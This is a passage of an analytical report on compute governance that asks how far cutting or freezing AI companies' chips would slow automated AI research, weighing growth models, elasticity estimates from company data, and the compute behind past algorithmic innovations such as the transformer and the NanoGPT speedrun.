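| Eight hours of thought at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 3.3 million |
| What models produce in AI research tests of up to eight hours | 500,000 | 1.6 million |
| What GPT-5 uses on software tasks that take people eight hours | 800,000 to 8 million | 100,000 to 1 million |

The middle row comes from Chan and colleagues. Epoch AI combines the other two rows to estimate 7 million workers for the whole of OpenAI, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Scaling this down to the cluster gives about 290,000 workers (15 per chip), with an interval from 17,000 to 12.5 million workers. An older method, which divides the chips' computing power by a guess at the human brain's, gives only about 4,000 workers.

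The estimates treat AI systems as equivalent to human workers only on tasks that AI can already do. Chan and colleagues assume that future systems with expert ability will need no more compute to run than today's. If an expert-level system needed ten times as many tokens for a day's work, the central estimate would fall to 29,000. That would still be more than the combined staff of all the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at about 10,000. If research required only enough compute to run the AI researchers, a limit on cluster size intended to prevent automated research would therefore have to be much lower than 20,000 chips.

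If the company gives half the cluster to experiments, about 146,000 AI researchers share 10,000 chips, and each gets the use of one chip for about an hour and forty minutes a day. A fivefold cut in compute reduces the number of AI researchers to about 29,000, but each still gets the same amount of chip time. If human researchers faced the same cut, there would be as many of them as before, each with a fifth of the chips.

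### The same path, taken more slowly

In the growth model, a permanent cut divides the pace of progress by k^λ at every level of software efficiency and leaves r, the returns to software research, unchanged. Software therefore passes through the same stages, but each takes k^λ times as long. An explosion that would have happened without the cut still happens later.

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast that acceleration could be if AI did all the research and neither compute nor data for experiments ran short. In their calculation, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, roughly the current rate, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If a fivefold cut in compute made each doubling take 3.5 times as long, the first would take 16 months and the ninth would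 end after five years. With their own λ of 1.40, the ninth would end after more than thirteen years.

A cut in compute causes much less delay if the government waits for clear signs of acceleration before imposing it. A cut at the start of that sequence of doublings adds about three and a half years. The ninth doubling takes only about 15 days at full compute, so a cut just before then would stretch it to 53 days, a delay of little more than five weeks.

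Better software gradually makes up for the missing chips. If the compute needed to run an AI researcher fell tenfold a year, a company would recover from a fivefold loss of researchers in about eight months at the old pace of progress, or about two and a half years at the slower pace. A company that is also buying chips would recover faster. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) assumes that effective compute, which counts both better algorithms and more hardware, grows about tenfold a year, and calculates that a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after little more than a year.

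Research is still slower than before the cut when the number of AI researchers recovers, because the easier ideas are gone by then. In the growth model, if compute is cut by a factor of k, software has to improve by a factor of k^(r/(r−1)) before progress is as fast as it was just before the cut. For a fivefold cut, that factor is 25 if r is 2 and more than 15,000 if r is 1.2. If r is 1 or less, the pace never recovers without more chips.

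This kind of leverage lasts longer than a threshold on training compute, which becomes less effective with every gain in efficiency. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the end of that process, when a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model and control through compute would probably no longer be feasible. Losing most of its chips would still slow a company's software progress, but it wouldn't prevent others from copying what the company has already found.

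### Human researchers and spare chips

Companies will probably automate research in stages, and a cut in chips leaves their human staff in place. Cunningham and colleagues give a rule for estimating how much this matters. If a company spends its budget efficiently and research has constant returns, raising one input by 1% raises total research input by 1% times that input's share of spending. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model. If chips made up the rest and λ is 0.78, the exponent on compute is 0.52, and a fivefold cut in compute slows progress by a factor of about 2.3. That is close to Greenblatt's figure for human researchers. The rule is exact only for small changes, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what companies spend on inference for research.

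Leverage can be much weaker if some tasks remain beyond AI. In Tadepalli's formula, which leaves out experiments, suppose only humans can do 10% of research tasks and the AI systems can supply 100 times as much labour as the human staff. With his σ of 0.61 for substitution between tasks, a fivefold cut in chips lowers research input from 68 times what the humans could produce alone to 20 times, a factor of 3.4. If the AI systems could supply 10,000 times as much labour as the staff, the same cut would lower research input only from 315 times to 248, a factor of less than 1.3, because the company would already have far more AI labour than its staff could make use of. Adding experiments to the model would restore some of the leverage, because extra AI researchers can't replace lost experiments.

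A company can also move chips into research from other uses, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) lists as safety work and serving customers. In the Epoch AI estimate, OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, 44% of which ran models, mostly for customers. If OpenAI had been willing to stop serving customers, it could have lost 44% of its chips without taking any from research and training.

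After a fivefold cut, the company would have 220,000 chips left. If it put them all into research and training, compute for those activities would fall by a factor of 2.8 instead of 5, and progress would slow by a factor of about 2.2 instead of 3.5. Few companies could keep this up for long, because they would have no chips left to serve the customers whose revenue pays for chips. A company could also protect research at the expense of safety work, which would defeat much of the purpose of slowing research down.

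Companies can also move chips between uses within research. Epoch AI expects leading companies to find it harder to keep expanding their total compute as construction times lengthen. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, it points out that they could still increase training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share. Experiments would then run short of compute first, and the search for better methods might slow before the newest model showed any sign of the shortage.

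### If only experiments count

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) instead assume that experiment compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress, so adding researchers, human or AI, does not speed it up. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion. It is also the assumption most favourable to control through chips.

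As before, cutting experiment compute by a factor of k immediately slows algorithmic progress by a factor of k^λ. The later effects differ because better software doesn't add to research input in this model. If the stock of chips stays fixed, progress keeps slowing as ideas get harder to find, so steady progress requires steady growth in compute.

Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by METR's time horizon, the task-length measure that Tadepalli also used. Between 2019 and 2025, both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at steady rates. Under the model, these trends imply that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the horizon's.

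They applied this to OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, AI systems would reach a 50% success rate in 2029 on tasks that take a person a month. With the slower growth in compute, they would reach it in 2033. For an 80% success rate on the same tasks, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require falls in the years of slow growth.

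Such delays come from slower growth in compute, and they lengthen for as long as growth is limited. A single cut has a smaller effect in this model. Whitfill and colleagues found that the horizon and compute had grown at nearly the same rate, so if a company lost four-fifths of its chips once and then resumed its old rate of growth, its horizon would end up about a fifth as long as it would otherwise have been. At one doubling every seven months, the company would remain about 16 months behind.

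The evidence for the model is modest. It predicts that within a family of AI models built with the same methods, the horizon should rise by the same percentage for every 1% of extra training compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found a good fit, though the gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models. Allowing for this lengthened the projected delays, from two years to seven for tasks that take a week. When they added human researchers as an input, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. None of these checks tests the assumption that AI labour can't replace experiments.

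The dates already look too late. Chan and colleagues report that the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024, and on that trend AI systems would handle tasks several months long by mid-2028. This faster doubling also casts doubt on the proportional rule, which holds only if growth in research compute sped up just as sharply. If it didn't, something besides compute has been driving progress, possibly AI's own help with the research.

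## Statistical estimates from company data

Whether AI labour can make up for missing experiments depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two. For years, the only measured values came from factories and national economies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from AI companies' behaviour and got either a value well above 1 or one close to zero, depending on how they defined chips' contribution to research.

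### Inferring σ from what companies buy

No company has published records of how much progress it made with different mixes of staff and chips, so Whitfill and Wu work from purchases. They assume that a company buys the cheapest mix of human labour and compute that yields the amount of research it wants. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the company shifts towards compute, and the size of the shift shows how easily one replaces the other:

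ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If σ is 2, compute per employee quadruples, so the ratio of compute spending to wage spending doubles. If σ is 0.5, compute per employee rises by only 41%, so that ratio falls. If compute keeps getting cheaper relative to wages and companies devote a growing share of their research budget to it, then under this model the two inputs are substitutes.

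Whitfill and Wu fit this equation by regression, giving each company its own constant so that permanent differences between companies don't affect the result. They also assume that AI did no research work before 2025.

Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023. Those spans add up to 25 company-years, though the main regressions report 27. Almost every figure needed some reconstruction:

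| Quantity | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | PitchBook headcounts | Researchers are a constant share of all staff |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's figures for notable models, added up by year | No change in years without a major release |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | A ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024 holds for every company and year |
| Wages | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); job adverts, salary websites and news reports for the rest | Salary is 40% of total pay |
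| Price of compute | Cloud rental prices, per operation | Which chips each company was using |

The figures for research compute are the weakest. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. The regressions assume a ratio of one to three instead of nine to one. Readers of an early version also pointed out that the method puts OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million, although the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024.

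Errors of this size don't affect the estimate of σ if they are the same every year, because the constant in the equation absorbs them. They do affect it if the ratio of experiment compute to training compute changed. For example, if companies moved compute from training into experiments over the decade, experiment compute per researcher grew faster than the data show, and the true σ in this equation is higher than the estimate.

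### Two definitions, two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 when they use research compute as the input. At that value, a company would use six times as much compute per employee if the relative price of compute halved. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 once they allow for the guesswork in the data. The larger error gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.3 to 3.9.

Another version of the estimate replaces the compute input with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, which is research compute divided by training compute. Trial runs may have to grow with the largest models to be informative, so a fixed amount of compute would buy fewer useful experiments as those models grow. With this definition, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with the guesswork included. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but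 this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

One set of purchases can support both answers. Suppose, using invented figures, that over some years the price of an operation falls tenfold, wages stay flat and a company doubles its staff. Suppose also that its largest training run and its research compute both grow 1,000-fold.

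- Counted in operations, compute has become 10 times cheaper relative to labour, and each employee has 500 times as much of it. A σ of 2.7 fits, because 10^2.7 is about 500.
- Counted in experiments at the scale of the largest model, each one takes 1,000 times as many operations at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much. The company can afford the same number as before for twice the staff, so each employee has half as many. A σ of 0.15 fits, because 100^0.15 is about 2.

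In the first count, companies bought far more of something as its price fell. In the second, the price rose and companies spent far more while buying only slightly less, which is what we would expect if they couldn't do without it.

The second count applies only if the smallest useful experiment grows in proportion to the largest model, but experiments don't have to be full-sized. If a run at a thousandth of the scale is just as informative, the company can do a thousand times as many, which changes the count only by a constant factor.

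Under a compromise between the two definitions, no positive σ fits the example. If the size of a useful experiment grew only with the square root of model size, each experiment would cost about three times as much, yet each employee would have 16 times as many. A positive σ implies that a company buys less of an input per employee when its relative price rises, so something besides relative prices would have to drive the purchases, such as a growing belief that larger models were worth the money. If that happened in reality, it would distort both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

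### What each answer implies for control over chips

If σ is 2.58, limiting experiments through a freeze on chips can't stop AI research from accelerating, but cutting the number of chips would still slow it by reducing how many AIs can do research.

If σ is close to zero, a compute freeze is much more effective. Whitfill and Wu show that for any σ below 1, software improvements alone can produce an intelligence explosion only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

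The effect of a cut is less obvious in this version, because the number of experiments depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute. A company that lost four-fifths of its chips and made its largest model a fifth as big could run as many experiments at that scale as before. In this version, its algorithms would improve at the same pace, but its largest model would be smaller. If the company refused to shrink its training run, the whole cut would come out of research compute. With one unit of research compute for every three of training compute, a cut of a quarter would leave nothing for experiments. So a σ near zero supports a freeze, but it doesn't show that a cut would have high leverage over research.

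A company might escape a freeze in a similar way. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments in this version, since they enlarge the effective size of the main training run as much as that of the trials. Readers of the early version replied that a company could stop raising its target and keep working on models of a fixed capability. Each gain in efficiency would then reduce the compute needed for an experiment, and the company could run more experiments on the same chips. That would work only as long as the company could make the discoveries it needed on models of that capability.

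### How much weight the estimates can bear

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions on different samples and with different methods (standard errors in brackets, before allowing for guesswork in the data):

| Variation | Company-years | σ, research compute | σ, frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
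| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, with substitutes in the compute column and complements in the experiments column. This is fair for the experiments column. In the compute column, however, a different way of pricing compute moves σ from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1 that separates substitutes from complements. The estimate from 2020 onwards, the years most like the present, is also too imprecise to rule out values below 1. The finding that labour and compute are substitutes is therefore less robust than the finding of complements.

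The estimates in the experiments column are steadier, but partly because of how Whitfill and Wu built the data. They set research compute at a third of training compute, so every company in every year can run exactly a third of a full-sized experiment, and the input they want to study never varies. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed a lot. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, as an explanatory variable and, divided by three, within the dependent variable. This helps produce the very close fit (an R² of 0.98). σ then captures only whether companies with a given level of training compute employed fewer people when labour became relatively expensive. They didn't, but a company racing to grow might keep hiring regardless of wages.

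This also weakens an argument for the experiments version. Whitfill and Wu observe that adding training compute to the regression changes the estimate of σ, which shouldn't happen if the compute version is right. But because the same numbers appear on both sides of the regression, the estimate can change even if the compute version is right. In favor of the compute version, they note that it uses somewhat better data.

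The way prices are set can bias the estimates in both versions. If researchers become better at using large clusters, companies will pay them more and also give them more chips, which will look like substitution in the regression. Whitfill and Wu try to correct for this by using only the part of wages that follows local pay for skilled workers, which AI companies presumably don't control. The results barely change, though in the experiments version the link between local pay and relative prices is slightly weaker than the usual rule of thumb requires. The method doesn't correct for bias from chip prices, which AI companies influence through their own demand and which Nvidia sets with little competition.

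The sample also has fewer independent observations than its size suggests. Chips got cheaper for all four companies over the same years, and much of the variation comes from the companies scaling up training at the same time, so the regressions in effect compare the start of one boom with its end. Standard errors calculated from only four companies tend to be too small.

Davidson's objections to the factory estimates also apply here, because the data don't include a vast increase in labour or researchers more capable than today's. Cunningham and colleagues now call the 2025 findings "inconclusive".

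### Why estimates of r straddle 1

Estimates of r, the returns to software research, have similar problems. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill reviewed them in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a November 2025 newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page. They also made their own estimates by comparing software progress with the number of papers published in each field. According to Tadepalli, they got 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09).

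Counting only language papers misses ideas that come from other fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and much of the inspiration for these came from computer vision. Counting all AI papers would include that work, but also a lot of research that never helped language models.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With compute weighted at two-thirds of research spending and labour at one-third, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. If software efficiency grew threefold a year over the same period, r is about 0.96. But this measure leaves out what OpenAI learned from universities and other companies. Research input probably grew more slowly in universities, so including their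 research would raise r.

Ho and Whitfill also lacked good measures of output. They had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they had to assume that progress was steady, although the arrival of reasoning models may have sped it up.

To see what these figures imply for a fixed stock of chips, Ho and Whitfill take the case where σ is exactly 1. Only labour's share of research then feeds back into the loop, so they divide r by three:

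| Measure of research input | r | r with chips fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on language models | 1.89 | 0.63 |
| Papers on computer vision | 1.26 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| OpenAI's staff and compute, with tenfold yearly progress | 2.0 | 0.67 |

The last row uses Ho's 2026 best guess for algorithmic progress. Every figure in the right-hand column is below 1, so progress would slow on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought had only halved its estimates for the same reason, and halving would bring the last row to exactly 1. Neither adjustment would be needed if better software proportionally reduced the compute that experiments need. The conclusion therefore depends on whether useful experiments must keep growing, which is the assumption that differs between Whitfill and Wu's two versions.

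Tadepalli's October 2026 re-estimate hasn't narrowed the range. He estimates efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and it exceeds 1 in 56% of his simulations. He calculated it by dividing progress by growth in staff alone. Including experiment compute, with Ho and Whitfill's weights, would have lowered it to 0.80. He also points out that nobody has estimated how easily AI researchers can replace human ones, which is a separate quantity from the σ that Whitfill and Wu measured.

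More data of the same kind may not help much, because Ho and Whitfill also doubt the model. Economists designed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. It sets no hard limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, without waiting for any trial to finish.

### Trials that vary compute

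Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further statistical analysis. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and how much of past software progress came from better data. Whitfill and Wu also said they planned randomised trials to measure σ.

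Cunningham and colleagues set out three designs in order of cost. A company could give teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute. It could do the same with AI labour in place of human labour. Or it could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

A survey about doublings could separate Whitfill and Wu's two answers, but not the values that matter most to the theory. Using the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights for labour and compute, the table shows how much research input rises when only labour increases:

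| σ | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 |

Progress has a ceiling if σ is 0.9 but not if it is 1, yet the two values can predict gains as close as 40% and 41%, which no manager could tell apart. To distinguish them, a trial would have to change the ratio of inputs at least tenfold. That is hard with human staff but easy with AI researchers, because a company can run as many copies as it likes.

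No company appears to have published a trial that randomised its researchers' compute. The nearest results come from AI agents working on small problems. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared AI coding agents that could each choose how much of a compute budget to use. Across 312 runs, with the agent and the model held fixed, runs that used more compute scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55. This doesn't show that extra compute caused the better scores, because an agent may keep going when its search is already going well.

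All 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the compute budget still completed the full 40 experiments, because the agents chose methods that needed less compute. So an agent can run as many experiments with much less compute, though agents that did so tended to score lower.

*RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI systems that do AI research, lets an experimenter set the agent's budget directly. The agent pays from this budget to generate data, train candidate models and evaluate them. The agent can check its balance at any time, and any training run in progress stops when the money runs out. An experimenter can measure how much an agent's results depend on its resources by changing only the budget.

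That would measure the return to resources as a whole. To estimate σ, the experimenter would also have to vary how much the agent can think separately from how many experiments it can run. To choose between Whitfill and Wu's two definitions, the experimenter would have to repeat the trial with target models of very different sizes and see whether the smallest useful experiment grew with them. At the largest sizes, only a company with enough chips for a frontier training run could do this.

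## How much compute past discoveries needed

Another way to judge how far AI research depends on chips is to estimate how much compute it took to invent the methods AI companies already use. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, did this for 36 improvements to pretraining and concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But researchers who measured how much such methods help have found that the largest gains appear mainly at large scale, which suggests that caps would matter a great deal. Most of this conflict disappears once we separate the compute needed to find a method from the compute needed to use it.

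### Thirty-six innovations and two caps

Peter Barnett of MIRI listed the methods that developers reported using for two openly published models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and for the three earlier models they build on. The methods range from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, to techniques for splitting a training run across thousands of chips.

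Barnett estimated two quantities for each method from its original paper. The first was total operations, which he got by adding up the training compute of every model in the paper, including those trained only for comparison. The second was hardware capacity, the number of operations per second the researchers' chips could perform. For example, "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, used about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips.

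Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible number of operations to develop. Nearly all of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so checking the result didn't require training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Work on one technique for dividing up training used chips equivalent to about 480 H100s.

Among the other methods, total operations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware capacity across the catalogue grew about 2.1-fold. The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. The near-zero estimate of σ assumes that the compute used in useful experiments grows as fast as that used in the largest models, but in Barnett's data it grew more slowly, roughly in line with a little more than the square root of training compute. This trend may reflect the compute researchers had rather than what they needed, since researchers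 with more hardware also used more operations.

Barnett then tested two caps. One limits total operations to the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model (usually estimated at about 2 × 10^21). The other limits hardware to eight H100s, which together perform about 8,000 trillion operations per second. He found that each cap would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

By the figures in his table, the cap on operations would have allowed 21 of the 36 discoveries, and the cap on hardware would have allowed 14 of the 23 that have a hardware figure. Of the 13 without one, 12 each took more operations than GPT-2, so the hardware figures are mostly missing for discoveries that used a lot of compute. Both caps together would have allowed 14 of the 36.

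Barnett thinks even these counts overstate the effect, because researchers would adapt. They could run smaller trials, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for ideas that need less compute. They could also run their chips for longer. Eight H100s at 40% of their maximum speed would perform 10^23 operations in about a year, so a cap on hardware with no time limit mostly causes delay.

The newer innovations in the table tended to need more compute. All eight from 2024 took more than training GPT-2 did, so the cap on operations would have blocked every one. Barnett projects that, if the trends continue, a typical innovation will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s by 2028. He accepts that caps at those levels could slow progress.

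Even so, 1,000 H100s are few for a leading company. After a fivefold cut, OpenAI would have had about 220,000, enough to run about 200 projects of that size at once if it used them for nothing else. Such a cut would leave enough compute for any single discovery, but the company could try fewer ideas each year. Barnett's test can't measure that loss because it only checks whether each discovery would have fitted under a cap.

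### Improvements that need scale

Barnett's count gives the transformer the same weight as a minor change to how a model handles text. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) instead measured the size of the gains. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. They call a method compute-independent if it helps by a similar amount at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps mainly at large scale.

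They trained small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), for 50,000 steps each. A gain below 1 means that the method made training less efficient:

| Method | What it does | Gain, 50 million | Gain, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
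| Rotary embeddings | Encode the order of words | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Moves data around the chip more efficiently | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when the model runs | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Skips many of the comparisons between words | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The first three helped or did no harm at both model sizes, though FlashAttention saved training time rather than operations. The last two made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one.

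This is weak evidence for the classification. The two model sizes differ only about twofold, and the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by half between them. The figures are also inconsistent. In the larger model, multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower error than the unmodified version, so their gains should be at least 1 under the preprint's definition.

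The team also did not test the methods with the largest gains. It relied on published results for the transformer (a 20- to 50-fold gain) and for mixture-of-experts models (7- to 11-fold), which use only part of the network for each word. In his report on the project, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) says that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. That figure seems to come from comparing the multipliers directly. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, the preprint's estimates give 86–89%.

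In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and his co-authors reached almost the same share using a different method. They took a small modern transformer and replaced its newer components one at a time. Most components gave less than a twofold gain, and together they helped less than their separate gains would suggest. The team then trained several designs at a range of sizes and extrapolated the results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the scale of notable models in 2023.

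By that estimate, training became about 3,360 times as efficient. This gain is the product of three factors: 352 from the switch from older networks to the transformer, 3.7 from a better balance between model size and training data, and 2.6 from everything else. The first two grow with scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

The 88% share from scale-dependent changes is more certain than the total of 3,360. When the team varied the difference in slope between the two network designs by 25%, while keeping the curves matched to the measured results at 10^16 operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total across that range.

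*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, had found that changing slopes had a negligible effect. But it inferred this from many teams' published results, and models grew larger over the years covered, so the effects of time and scale are hard to separate. Gundlach's team varied scale directly, but only on tiny models.

Their 88% figure could even be too low, because they assumed that mixture-of-experts designs give a constant twofold gain. In August 2026, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cited one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10^20. In both studies, the gain grew with compute.

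### From recurrent networks to the transformer

Before 2017, the leading language models were recurrent networks, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory). A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and must update a fixed-size memory after each token before it can start on the next. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 steps in a row, and chips built to do thousands of calculations at once are idle for much of that time. Any information the network needs from the first sentence must also remain in its memory through hundreds of updates.

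A transformer compares each token directly with every earlier one instead of keeping a running memory of this kind. It draws most on the tokens that help predict what comes next. During training it can make all these comparisons at once, so the number of sequential steps doesn't grow with the length of the text. The drawback is that it needs many comparisons, about half a million for 1,000 tokens and four times as many for 2,000.

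Doing the work in parallel let companies spread one training run over far more chips, but that doesn't explain Gundlach's result, which is measured in operations rather than hours. His team found that transformers make better use of each extra operation. As compute C grows, a modern transformer's error above a floor that no model can beat falls in proportion to C^−0.093, and an LSTM's in proportion to C^−0.067. To keep up with a transformer that gets ten times as much compute, an LSTM would need about 24 times as much. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute.

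Gundlach and colleagues measured a gap of 7.9 at around 10^15 operations, which an H100 at full speed performs in about one second. They put the gap at about 77 for the compute that models used in 2017 and extrapolated it to 352 for 2023, even for a transformer with older components and a poorer balance of model size and data.

Researchers could see that the transformer was better with far less compute than 2023 levels. Sanderson and colleagues based their estimate of a 20- to 50-fold gain on the translation results in the original 2017 paper. All the experiments in that paper used 2% of the compute that trained GPT-2. The transformer had by far the largest gain in Gundlach's reconstruction, but it needed the fourth-least compute of the 27 improvements in Barnett's catalogue that took a measurable number of operations.

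### Finding, proving and profiting

For discoveries like this, researchers need compute to find an idea, to prove that it works at the scale they care about, and to benefit from it in a full training run. Barnett mainly measured the compute needed to find ideas, and Gundlach's team measured how the benefit depends on scale.

The XLab group drew the same distinction. They defined compute-dependence by the scale at which a method's benefits appear, and noted that researchers may first think of the method in small experiments. The distinction also explains why two accounts of the project differ in emphasis. The preprint stresses that restricting hardware can't stop all progress, because some methods help at any scale. Josephson stresses that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate, which makes a software intelligence explosion harder to achieve.

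Multi-query attention was discovered well before most developers benefited from it. Its inventor published it in 2019, and in tests it cut the time to generate each token about twelvefold. It did not make training more efficient, and few developers adopted it at first because models were still small enough that memory was not a serious constraint. It became important once models had grown.

Other ideas take a lot of compute even to discover. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model and relatively little on more data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. That study took about 10^23 operations, roughly fifty times the compute used to train GPT-2. According to the formula Gundlach's team derived, the Chinchilla recipe saves only about a fifth of the compute at 10^20 operations,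 so researchers limited to that scale would have gained little from the discovery.

Proving that a method works often takes more compute than the original research. Barnett acknowledges that he counted only the papers that introduced each method, and that confirming a method at scale may take much more compute. METR notes that researchers may not be able to judge some changes to pretraining accurately until they spend millions of dollars on training, though small trial runs can serve as a guide.

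The most direct effect of a freeze on chips would be that old ideas no longer produced larger efficiency gains each year as models grew. Forethought used an earlier version of Gundlach's results to estimate what would have happened if training compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency would have improved 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of the 155-fold gain would have come from the transformer.

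Progress under a future freeze would not necessarily also be half as fast. If each new scale makes new improvements possible, companies that stopped at a high level of compute might have more left to find than they would have had at 10^18 operations. Forethought makes this point about a possible software intelligence explosion. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes the similar point that, if progress depends on scale, better algorithms may add much more capability at a large fixed budget than at a small one. In that case, an earlier freeze would leave less room for software progress.

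Less compute can also make an idea harder to recognise. Forethought points out that if nobody had yet invented the transformer, at today's scale even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM. At a small scale, a promising design may have only a slight advantage, which researchers can easily miss because they have spent years tuning the old design. A large cut in compute could therefore make ideas harder to find as well as harder to use.

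### A contest on eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun shows how much researchers can do with experiments that use little compute. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s, exactly the hardware that Barnett's cap would allow. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds, a 31-fold speed-up. A run at the latest record takes less than 10^18 operations, so the compute that trained GPT-2 would be enough for about 3,000 such runs.

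The contest's third record introduced Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network's parameters during training, and the developers of two much larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. A single machine can therefore be enough to find a valuable improvement to pretraining.

But the speedrun drew heavily on research done elsewhere, some of it with far more compute. METR sorted the records by where the ideas came from. Methods that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0, and new inventions for only 1.6.

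Progress at this scale has also been fairly slow when measured in operations. METR cites two analyses that found efficiency gains of about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year since GPT-2, below the twofold to sixfold in most estimates for the field. In one of them, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach used the speedrun to check his earlier findings. We would expect this lower rate if much of the progress measured elsewhere comes from larger training runs.

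Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human. METR judged all four fairly shallow improvements, though similar to recent human ones. One agent found a bug that people had missed for months, in which the program silently ignored one of its settings.

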